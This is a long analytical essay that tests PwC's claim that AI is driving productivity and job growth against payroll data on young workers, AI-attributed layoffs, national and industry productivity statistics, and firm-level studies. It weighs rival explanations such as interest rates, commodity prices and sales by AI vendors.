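PwC concludes from the headcount figures and a survey of executives that AI "may actually be a job expander". Its data on job ads is less encouraging for people starting out. PwC grouped ads asking for no more than two years of experience by the occupation's exposure to AI. The number of these ads has stayed flat only in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

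The data come from Canada, Singapore, Britain and the United States, with about 73% of the job ads from the United States, though PwC describes the result as global. In a note under the chart, PwC warns that AI isn't necessarily the cause. It also reports that 49% of chief executives expect AI to reduce their junior hiring over the next three years, compared with 12% for senior hiring.

PwC divides the exposed entry-level jobs in the United States into two groups. Between 2019 and 2025, ads for "seniorised" jobs, which now require skills once typical of experienced staff, grew 35%, while ads for the rest fell 10%. PwC advises young workers to develop senior skills fast.

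The method partly builds in this result. A skill counts as new in an occupation if entry-level ads mentioned it no more than five times in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. Because these thresholds are counts rather than shares, skills qualify more easily in occupations with a growing number of ads. Suppose 0.4% of the entry-level ads for an occupation mention mentoring in both years. If the number of ads grows from 1,000 to 3,000, mentions rise from four to twelve, and mentoring can qualify as a new skill even though each ad is no more likely to mention it. If the number of ads shrinks, mentoring can't qualify at that share. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect only growth in the number of ads.

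### Payroll records of young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the best-known evidence on young workers in exposed jobs. PwC cites an earlier version of their study as finding a 16% decline in entry-level jobs in exposed fields, but the figure was a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25.

For the August 2026 revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could speed up the work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

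Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Jobs did not collapse, but they grew more slowly than one would expect from a "job expander". PwC's exposed companies, by contrast, grew faster than the least exposed ones.

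The result for young workers is similar using the scores from Felten and colleagues, on which PwC modelled its own. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves give good reasons for caution. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when the researchers allow for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, although they had returned to about their earlier position by November 2022. A large official survey shows a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the payroll data. Much of the difference between the two sources is in education,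 health care and public administration, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

An independent study gives the idea some support but weakens the case that AI is the cause. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses official US employment records grouped by industry, as PwC's companies are. In the most exposed industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell about 13% between 2021–22 and the end of 2025, while employment of people aged 35 to 44 held steady or rose slightly. Young workers' employment fell about 16% relative to that of older workers, after subtracting the same comparison for other industries.

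Meng and Chen then made the same calculation for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermath. The relative losses were about 15% and 18%, long before chatbots could do the work. In those episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, and the recent decline is unusually large for a period without a downturn. In household survey data, their estimate of the recent relative loss ranges from 2% to 12%, depending on how they combine the data.

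The gap in the payroll data comes from less hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. A general hiring slowdown could explain part of it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the argument that such a slowdown can shrink the youngest group without any employer targeting it. If a company has 400 employees aged 22 to 25, about 100 turn 26 each year. If it halves all hiring, the youngest group shrinks quickly, while the older groups keep most of their members and gain the people who age into them. But this alone doesn't explain why young workers in less exposed jobs did better.

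### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and said were because of AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which seem to matter most for young workers. As of June, Goldman separately estimated AI's net effect as a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

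The number of job cuts that American employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that it rose to 20,992 in November, or 28% of all announced cuts. That brought the total for the first eleven months of 2026 to 142,393, compared with the 54,694 that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gives for the same months of 2025.

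By contrast, announced cuts for all reasons fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, and hiring plans rose, according to the firm's latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). So AI's share of announced cuts grew from about 5% to 21%.

Insurance is one of PwC's two examples of a highly exposed sector. Insurers announced 13,921 job cuts in those eleven months, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and November was their worst month on record. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI.

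A company's announcement that it is cutting jobs because of AI doesn't prove that AI took over the work. The company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may cut staff to pay for AI. Some plans also take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

### How companies can grow while young workers lose out

These findings measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. PwC counts everyone at large surviving companies around the world, whatever their job. The payroll study tracks occupations and age groups in the United States. Layoff counts include announced job cuts but not the jobs companies add.

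A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 employees in 2022, 100 of them aged 22 to 25. Over the next three years, it hires fewer graduates, and the number of employees in that age group falls by 20. It lays off 30 older employees, citing AI as the reason. It also hires 130 experienced people and buys a company with 120 employees, ten of them young.

The insurer now has 1,200 employees, so PwC would record 20% growth, the same as for the most exposed companies since 2022. The number of young employees has fallen 10%, to 90, and the layoff count has risen by 30. The insurer and the company it bought started with 1,120 employees together, so actual employment grew only 7%.

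Young workers are also too small a group to affect a company's total headcount much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and only a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs reduces total employment by less than 1%, so PwC's headcount chart would look almost the same without that fall.

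## Whether AI explains the gap between sectors

In its 2025 report, PwC asked whether AI was causing exposed industries to grow faster and answered, "We can't prove causation with certainty". It put those industries' lead at 17.1% then and has since put it at 7.7%, so its evidence now looks weaker, but its wording has become firmer. Its 2026 claims range from "strongly linked" to "driving a productivity boom", and in the full report PwC also describes an "AI-driven divergence" between companies.

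Under its chart of entry-level job ads, PwC warns against assuming that AI is the cause. The same warning would apply to the productivity chart, but PwC included it only with the result that makes AI look harmful.

PwC's case for causation is that the gap widened after 2022, when AI use took off, and in the sectors where AI can do the most. This kind of comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's growth from the other's over the same years to remove the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a worldwide slump. Between 2022 and 2025, revenue per employee grew 9.6% at the most exposed companies and 4.5% at the least exposed, so the most exposed group gained about 5% on the other.

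That 5% measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown equally fast, which is a strong assumption for sectors as different as insurance and mining. The 5% would also reflect anything else that helped the exposed sectors or held back the others after 2022. PwC's methods document describes no adjustment for interest rates, prices or company size.

One of PwC's surveys also makes a large effect harder to believe. Only 8% of chief executives told PwC that AI had generated more than a slight increase in revenue in the past year. In 2025 alone, revenue per employee in the exposed group rose 2.7% relative to the least exposed group. For 8% of the exposed companies to produce that gain, AI would have had to raise their revenue per employee by about a third in a year, assuming they were of average size. But the survey doesn't rule out PwC's explanation, because many slight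 increases could add up to the same gain, and AI can also raise revenue per employee by letting a company hire fewer people.

### Other explanations for the gap

Banks and insurers take in more money when interest rates rise, even if their employees work no differently. Central banks raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, and financial services is among PwC's most exposed sectors. If a bank with 1,000 employees and $10 billion in loans raises its average loan rate from 4% to 6%, its interest income rises from $400 million to $600 million, and its revenue per employee rises by half. If banks like this had a tenth of the exposed group's revenue in 2022, they would raise the whole group's revenue per employee by 5%, enough to explain its entire gain since then.

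The effect is much smaller if PwC's revenue figures subtract the interest banks pay. If the bank paid its depositors $50 million before and $200 million afterward, its net interest income rose only 14%, from $350 million to $400 million, and the group's figure rose 1.4%. PwC doesn't specify which figure it used for banks.

The timing doesn't fit very well either. The most exposed group gained almost nothing on the least exposed in 2023, when interest rates were reaching their peak. It made nearly all its gains in 2024 and 2025, when most of the big central banks were cutting them. Some of the extra income would have arrived late, though, because banks and insurers earn the higher rate on fixed-rate loans and bonds only as the old ones mature.

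Commodity prices affect revenue per employee in the least exposed group. If mining companies earned a fifth of the group's revenue in 2022, and their prices then fell by a quarter, the group's revenue per employee would fall by 5%. Without that fall, the group's revenue per employee would have grown about 9.5%, practically the same as in the most exposed group.

Official American data, which remove price changes, give some support to this. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that mining contributed little or nothing to national productivity growth in the 2010s but made a meaningful contribution after late 2022. So at least one of PwC's low-exposure sectors was doing better in real terms while its group's revenue figures stalled. But the years don't match closely. Euro-area producer prices, a rough guide to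 commodity prices, fell most in 2024, the least exposed group's best year after 2022.

The end of the pandemic could have widened or narrowed the gap. If some of the least exposed sectors were still recovering after 2022, their rebound would have narrowed it. Many technology companies, however, hired heavily during the pandemic. If the exposed companies had 5% more staff than they needed in 2022, growing enough to need them all would account for the whole productivity gain. But companies with surplus staff would normally slow their hiring, and the exposed companies' headcount grew faster, by 6.7% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, compared with about 6.1% a year from 2018 to 2022.

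A more serious alternative explanation is that the gains came from companies that sell AI. PwC's exposed quarter probably includes software publishers, which ranked near the top of the original index. If an insurer pays a software company $10 million a year for useless AI tools, the software company's revenue rises by $10 million and the insurer's stays the same, so the exposed group's total revenue rises. If PwC measured value added, the insurer's extra cost would cancel the software company's gain.

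This effect could be large, because the biggest technology companies have so much revenue. The exposed quarter has about 13,000 companies. If their average revenue were $1 billion, five technology companies with revenue of $250 billion each would account for almost a tenth of the group's total. If those five raised their revenue per employee by half, the group's figure would rise by nearly 5%.

The timing fits too, since spending on AI was still climbing in 2024 and 2025. Official data also suggest that technology suppliers played a part. Çakır Melek and Miller found that productivity gains in the information sector had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications toward publishing and toward data processing and hosting, while computer systems design was one of two industries that accounted for most of the gains in professional services. Growth of this kind would still be an effect of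 AI, but an insurer or an architecture practice couldn't use it to judge what to expect from using AI.

The last rival is older technology. Companies in exposed sectors do most of their work on computers, so they had the most to gain from the cloud services and other software they bought before ChatGPT, and such investments can take years to pay off. The exposed group was already gaining about 0.65% a year on the least exposed between 2018 and 2022. If that had simply continued, it would account for about 2% of the 5%, leaving 3% for AI and everything else. By 2024, the last year for which PwC has reasonably complete accounts, the exposed group had gained 2.1% since 2022. Subtracting the earlier trend leaves only 0.8%. (The earlier trend is itself uncertain, because it depends on two years, and 2022 was an unusual year for commodity prices.)

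Education makes it even harder to isolate the effect of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* (2025) reports that productivity tended to grow faster in industries where AI use was more common, but also in industries with more graduates. These are often the same industries, so productivity gains that graduates bring for reasons unrelated to AI could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Similarly, the employment gap for young workers halved once researchers accounted for education.

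Higher interest income, lower commodity prices and a few booming technology companies could each account for a percentage point or two of the 5%, so none of them has to explain all of it.

### Tests that would separate them

PwC could run most of the useful tests with data it already has or could easily get. The simplest would be to recalculate the gap without the largest technology companies, then do the same for financial companies and for mining companies. If the exposed group still led by around 7.7% with all three groups removed, then interest rates, commodity prices and AI sales could explain very little of the lead. If the lead disappeared when PwC removed 20 companies, it would reflect those companies' results rather than a pattern across AI-exposed sectors.

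PwC could also repeat the comparison for years before 2018, since Orbis has accounts going back well over a decade. The exposed group has gained about 1.6% a year on the least exposed since 2022. If the same sectors were also gaining 1.6% a year between 2011 and 2018, PwC would have no reason to credit generative AI with the recent gain. Its case would be much stronger if the two groups had grown at the same rate for years and diverged only after 2022. For a fair comparison, PwC would need a new sample for the earlier period, because companies that appear in both 2011 and 2025 are an even more select group of survivors.

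The two middle quarters of the sample would provide another check. If AI raises productivity wherever people can use it, growth should generally rise with exposure. In PwC's 2025 edition, growth rose from each quarter to the next, by 5.8, 1.4 and 11.3 percentage points. The middle quarters were almost level, and more than half of the total increase came between the top two quarters. A few booming industries at the top, such as software, would produce this pattern. AI would also produce it if it made much difference only above a certain level of exposure. The missing 2026 figures for the middle quarters would show whether the jump at the top remains under the new method.

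All of these tests still measure exposure to AI rather than actual use. The most informative test would compare heavy and light users of AI *within* a sector. Higher interest rates help insurers whether or not they use AI, so rates can't explain why an insurer that uses AI heavily raises productivity faster than one that bans it. Better management could still explain the difference, because well-run companies may adopt AI sooner.

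*AI Utilization and Economic Performance* makes this kind of comparison across American states. It combines a Gallup survey of how often workers use AI with a Census Bureau survey of employers, and links them to employment, earnings and real output from 2016 to 2024. The statistical model removes permanent differences between, say, insurance in Ohio and insurance in Texas, as well as anything that affects insurance nationwide in a given year. It therefore tests whether an industry grew faster in the states where its workers use AI more.

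The figures for AI use come from 2025 and 2026, after the growth they are supposed to help explain, so industries that had already done well may have had more money to spend on AI. The early years of the data help check this, because if the industries that now use AI the most were already pulling ahead in 2018, generative AI can't have caused that early lead.

### National productivity figures

National statistics avoid many of the problems with PwC's measure because they use real output per hour and include companies that closed. But they also reflect many influences unrelated to AI.

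US output per hour at nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth over shorter periods is too erratic to be very informative. Newsroom America reports annualized growth of 1.4% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third.

Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) puts average productivity growth at about 2.4% a year over the previous three years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. That is a big improvement, but it began before most companies had adopted AI. The latest annual figure is also slightly below the three-year average, even though AI use has kept spreading. One wouldn't expect that if AI were behind most of the improvement, unless something else was slowing productivity at the same time.

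The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Labour productivity, UK* that British productivity grew 2.5% over the same year and output per worker grew 2.0%. These are the first headline figures from a new method of estimating hours worked. The old method relied on asking people how long they had worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that it increasingly overestimated hours and so underestimated productivity growth. The correction raised estimated growth for 2009–2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year.

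McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, in *Q3 2026*, calculate that British output per hour is now 8.8% above its 2019 level on the new method and 3.4% above it on the old one. Even the higher figure is only about 1.2% a year, no faster than the revised rate for the decade before the pandemic. The case for an AI effect in Britain therefore depends on the recent pickup. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption may partly explain the economy's good performance. Two of the three service industries that contributed most to GDP growth in the third quarter were information and communication and professional services, which fits the idea, but the third was administrative and support services. A proper check by industry will have to wait for the revised industry figures that the ONS will publish in early 2027.

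The same AI tools are available elsewhere in Europe, where growth has been weaker. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report that in the third quarter of 2026 Italy's economy didn't grow and France's shrank. GDP over a single quarter is a poor guide to productivity, but these figures show that access to AI doesn't guarantee a boom.

The BLS also lowered its estimates of hours worked in the US for every quarter from Q2 2024 to Q3 2025. It left output unchanged, which raised estimated productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The British revision, 0.6 percentage points a year, is more than half the difference in annual growth between PwC's two groups. Revisions this large to estimates of hours make it hard to detect a modest effect of AI in national totals.

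### Productivity by industry

Figures for individual industries are closer to PwC's comparison. The Productivity Institute reports that American manufacturing productivity grew 0.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 2.0% for all business outside farming. Manufacturing ranks sixth of eight on PwC's exposure index, so its slower growth fits the direction of PwC's finding, although half of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

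Çakır Melek and Miller provide the closest independent check. They matched data on output per hour in American industries from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago with a Census Bureau survey of whether businesses use AI. Unlike PwC's data, theirs measure actual AI use and inflation-adjusted output.

Total productivity growth in their data was about 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, more than double the 1.2% of the 2010s. But nearly two-thirds of the economy, taken together, added nothing to that growth. When they ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added them up, the running total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy.

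The four leading contributors partly match PwC's account. Two of them, information and professional services, are highly exposed to AI. The other two were real estate and retail trade, which belongs to consumer markets, a sector PwC ranks seventh of eight for exposure. Finance, at or near the top of PwC's ranking, wasn't among the four, even though it is a large industry. If the exposed companies' revenue grew quickly because of banks and insurers, official statistics give little sign that real output per hour grew with it.

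Çakır Melek and Miller then compared AI use with productivity growth directly, for the period from late 2023 to mid-2025. Their fitted line is

$$g = 0.80 + 0.20\,a$$

where $g$ is an industry's annual productivity growth in percent and $a$ is the percentage of its businesses that use AI. An industry where 30% of businesses use AI would be expected to grow 6.8% a year, and one where 10% do would be expected to grow 2.8%. The relationship is statistically significant, and differences in AI use account for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

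This is better evidence than PwC's, but the slope is too steep to be the effect of AI alone. If it were, productivity at an average-sized business that uses AI would grow 20 percentage points a year faster than at an average-sized one that doesn't, which hardly anybody believes. More likely, industries with more AI use were also growing faster for other reasons. Çakır Melek and Miller call the relationship suggestive and point out that fast growth may lead to AI adoption rather than the other way round.

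AI use was much worse at explaining which industries drove the national pickup. It accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, despite lower AI use. An industry's contribution depends partly on its size, so a small industry could gain a great deal from AI without having much effect on the national total. But the comparison with the 2010s also removes some long-standing differences between industries, and little relationship with AI remains without them.

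*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) measures AI use by the time workers save with generative AI, based on a quarterly survey of American workers. It compares the time saved in each industry with how far the industry's productivity had departed from its pre-pandemic trend. Subtracting the trend stops an industry that has always grown quickly from counting in AI's favour. One percentage point more time saved went with 2.7 points faster productivity growth, with a correlation of 0.32, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

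A correlation of 0.32 means time savings account for about a tenth of the variation between industries. The 2.7 is again suspiciously large, because if workers save 1% of their hours and use that time as productively as the rest, output per hour should rise by about 1%. Either AI does much more than save time, for example by improving quality, or the industries that save the most time have other advantages. Bick and colleagues don't claim the result proves cause and effect.

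Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours, which they estimate would raise the productivity of the entire workforce by 1.1%. Their estimate of the time saved is perhaps more useful for judging PwC's result than one that depends on comparing industries. If the gain was twice the average in the most exposed sectors and half the average in the least exposed, productivity would have risen about 1.7 percentage points more in the most exposed sectors.

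Productivity in PwC's exposed group rose 2.1% from 2022 to 2024, and about 5% from 2022 to 2025. AI could plausibly account for most of the gain up to 2024, but only about a third of the gain up to 2025 unless time savings grew a lot that year. The calculation depends on guesses about the two groups, on workers' own estimates of the time they save, and on the assumption that they use that time productively. Still, it suggests that AI's effect was already large enough to matter, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss PwC's explanation entirely.

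### Whether AI is visible in national productivity

Economists agree that American productivity growth has improved but disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI, partly because different measures produce different results.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares labour productivity with total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together. If an architecture practice buys faster computers and produces more designs per hour, its labour productivity rises. Its total factor productivity rises only by the part of the gain that the new computers don't account for. Since 2022, labour productivity has grown solidly and total factor productivity only modestly, which suggests that much of the growth in labour productivity came from giving workers more and better equipment.

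The letter uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth, like that of the late 1990s. As of the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity but 21% based on total factor productivity. PwC's measure resembles labour productivity, since it counts the whole increase when a company raises its revenue per employee by spending heavily on computers.

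The optimists' best argument is that the internet boom also looked uncertain when it began. When the San Francisco researchers ran their model using only data up to 1997, labour productivity again gave a stronger signal than total factor productivity, but neither made it certain that a boom had begun, although one had. The model would also give mixed signals at the start of a temporary improvement, so the resemblance is more a reason to wait for further data than to be confident that another boom has started.

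Sceptics point out that average productivity can rise because the workforce has changed. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* published in The Nightly, argues that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. If 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $40, the average is $94. When the ten leave, the average rises 6%, though nobody has become more productive.

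The loss of the least productive workers matters less for PwC's comparison than for the national total. Construction and similar work is probably concentrated in the least exposed group, so losing its least productive workers would raise that group's measured productivity and narrow the gap.

Other researchers think most of the gains are still to come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, describes research by Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan at the St. Louis Fed. They used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The calls came from 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of the sentences about productivity mentioned AI, but about 95% of those described gains that executives expected in the future. That share has barely changed since 2023. If AI were already producing a boom at large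 companies, their executives would probably be telling investors about it.

Kalyani expects AI to spread slowly because earlier technologies typically took 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and companies. A lag of only three to five years would be much shorter than that. AI may spread faster than older technologies because a company can start using a chatbot far more quickly than a factory could be rebuilt around electric motors, but reorganising work around the chatbot may still take years.

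Ozkan suggests that some gains may already exist but be hard to see. When AI makes marketing copy or animation cheap to produce, customers also pay less for it, and the lower prices can offset the higher output. In principle, official statistics correct for this by adjusting for prices, but they will miss the gain if their price indices don't capture the price drop. PwC's revenue figures aren't adjusted for prices, so they would miss the gain either way.

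## What companies that use AI report and record

Danish workers who use AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earn about 9% more than similar workers in the same occupation who neither use chatbots nor are encouraged to. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, followed the same people through official pay records and found that the whole difference existed before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbots did not cause it.

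Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't improves on PwC's comparison by measuring AI use instead of exposure, but it has the same problem. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used surveys from Europe and the United States and found that AI adoption is closely correlated with how companies manage their staff. In Denmark, an employer with twice the productivity of another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use.

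A fair comparison may still be possible. Within an occupation, the age, size, productivity and other recorded features of Danish employers explained only 1.3% of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots, so many similar employers made different choices.

### Effects on productivity

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) links company accounts from Orbis, the database PwC used, to a yearly European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 companies in the European Union and 800 in the United States. The survey counts a company as an AI user if it uses big data analytics and AI in its operations, a broad measure that may include companies that do good statistical analysis but use little AI. By this measure, 45% of companies with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. The survey leaves out financial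 companies, so higher interest income at banks and insurers can't have affected the result.

Because companies choose whether to adopt AI, the researchers look at what similar American companies do. Suppose an Italian machine maker resembles ten American ones in sector, size, investment, innovation and management, and six of the ten use AI. The Italian company gets a value of 60%, whether or not it uses AI itself. The researchers use these values to predict AI use in Europe, then test whether companies with higher predicted use are more productive. If the Italian owner buys AI after a good year, the purchase doesn't change what the American companies do, so it can't create the result.

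Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI use raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Most of the gain was at medium and large companies.

The matching may reintroduce part of the original problem. A well-managed Italian company is matched with well-managed American companies, which probably use AI more, so its predicted AI use is high partly because it is well managed. Also, 800 American companies are not many to cover every combination of sector and size.

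Even taken at face value, an effect of 4% is too small to produce the 7.7% gap PwC found. If every company in the most exposed group used AI and none in the least exposed group did, the most exposed group would be 4% ahead. At more realistic adoption rates of 60% and 30%, its lead would be 1.2%. The biggest companies, which dominate a pooled total, may gain more than average, but doubling the effect to 8% would raise that lead only to 2.3%.

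Evidence from American factories points the other way. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that factories using more AI were *less* productive, at least at first. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey that asked plant managers about AI in six business functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and about particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used, and estimated its effect in three ways:

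| Comparison | Data | Change in productivity with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, after allowing for differences in other software, management, equipment and education | Plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| Plants whose managers did or didn't name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier | Plants in 2021 | −44% |
| The same companies before and after adoption | About 55,000 companies, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

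Productivity here means total factor productivity, which takes account of equipment as well as labour.

To estimate the 44%, McElheran and colleagues needed something that makes a plant more likely to use AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. They chose whether its managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers didn't name it used about 8% more AI and were less productive. The method divides the difference in productivity by the difference in AI use. If the 8% means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the plants differed in productivity by only about 5%, and dividing by 0.08 magnified that difference to the 44%. Any error in the 5% is magnified by the same factor.

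One possible error of this kind is that the managers who named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, only 12% of the total, were the ones who had looked into AI seriously enough to know what they lacked. If those managers run better plants, the comparison would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect. McElheran and colleagues checked plants that make small custom orders and plants that belong to single-plant companies, two groups where expertise made no significant difference to AI use. They found no significant difference in productivity there either. That is reassuring, but these plants aren't much like the rest.

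*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* applies the 44% only to plants that were on the edge of adopting AI, about 3% of the sample. An earlier abstract announced "causal evidence", while the December 2025 version more cautiously describes the estimate as part of "a collage of evidence". The losses of 1% to 2% are easier to believe than the 44%.

The European gain and the American loss could both be real, because the two studies measure productivity differently. If a factory buys $10 million of robots and software and its output per worker rises 4%, its labour productivity has improved. But if that much equipment would normally have raised output per worker by 6%, its total factor productivity has fallen. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the European gain to "capital deepening", meaning more equipment and software for each worker, which would fit this account. (In their abstract, they infer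 this from the absence of job losses, which isn't enough to establish it.)

This can't be the full explanation, because McElheran and colleagues also found lower labour productivity in their comparison based on expertise. The factories were using AI before chatbots became common, mostly in physical production, where mistakes can be costly.

### The J-curve

When a company adopts a major new technology, its performance may fall before rising above its starting level. Economists call this a J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Earlier research on American companies attributed part of the dip to a measurement problem. Companies spend time and money on training and new ways of working, and statisticians count the cost right away but don't count the results as an investment.

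McElheran and colleagues argue that in factories the early losses are real. They give the example of a production line where an AI system learns the best machine settings by trying different ones. Some will be worse than the old settings, so the line produces less until the system has learned. The company may also run a second line as a backup.

The researchers found signs of this kind of disruption. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between stages of production, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. Many of these older plants had dropped established management practices, such as having ordinary workers review the plant's performance figures, and the researchers estimate that this explains about half of their losses. But these findings rely on the same comparison that produced the 44%, so the size of the effects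 is doubtful.

The later gains were smaller. Companies that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while total manufacturing employment fell 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with labour productivity growth about two percentage points higher over the period.

MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the early decline as temporary. That is true only of companies that survived until 2021, because the growth figures exclude the rest. PwC's sample has the same survivorship bias, but the bias matters more in the MIT Sloan paper because a company may close if its decline after adopting AI is severe enough.

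PwC's figures are consistent with a J-curve. The exposed companies gained almost nothing on the others in 2023, then pulled ahead in 2024 and 2025, as if they had spent a year adjusting. But nearly any result fits a J-curve, because poor performance can be attributed to the initial dip and good performance to the recovery. Testing the idea requires separate evidence that companies are going through an adjustment, such as the half-finished goods in the factories. PwC's data on revenue, headcount and staff costs contain no such evidence.

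The factory study supports one piece of PwC's advice, that companies should use AI to pursue growth and not just efficiency. PwC bases this advice on its own survey, which linked growth to better returns. McElheran and colleagues found that companies focused on new products and new markets had significantly smaller early losses from AI. They found no such benefit for companies competing mainly on low costs. This result comes from government surveys of manufacturers conducted before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't depend on executives' opinions of their own AI projects.

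### Effects on jobs and pay

PwC found that exposed companies were hiring faster and raising pay more, and suggested AI was the reason. The Danish study is a good check on this because it covers only highly exposed occupations and separates people and workplaces that use chatbots from those that don't.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly official records of pay and hours. They then compared how these had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation, adjusting for age, sex, experience and differences in earlier trends.

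Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no detectable difference to users' pay or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. When the researchers asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

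Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't grow or shrink relative to the others either, and total hours again differed by no more than 2%. In PwC's data, headcount at the most exposed companies rose 4.6% relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. If AI use had caused that, Danish employers that encouraged chatbots should have been hiring faster than similar employers that didn't. Aldasoro and colleagues also found no effect on employment, although workers at the European companies using AI earned more.

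The comparison of workplaces is weaker than it looks, however, because people use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it. Even where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Encouragement alone raised daily use only to 18%. If chatbots matter mainly to daily users, the effect on each of them would have to be about 18% to change a workplace's total by 2%. The comparison of individual workers doesn't have this weakness.

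The Danish study can't show whether chatbots raised productivity, because it could link company accounts only up to 2022. Pay is a poor substitute for a productivity measure, since an employer may keep the gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, the European study, found that productivity rose without any change in the number of jobs, and the same could have happened in Denmark.

Among chatbot users, 85% reported spending at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbots also created work. At workplaces that promoted them, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking output or making sure people followed the rules, and about a quarter was fitting chatbots into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of them, largely dealing with students' use of AI.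 This new work may be necessary, but it doesn't bring a company any revenue.

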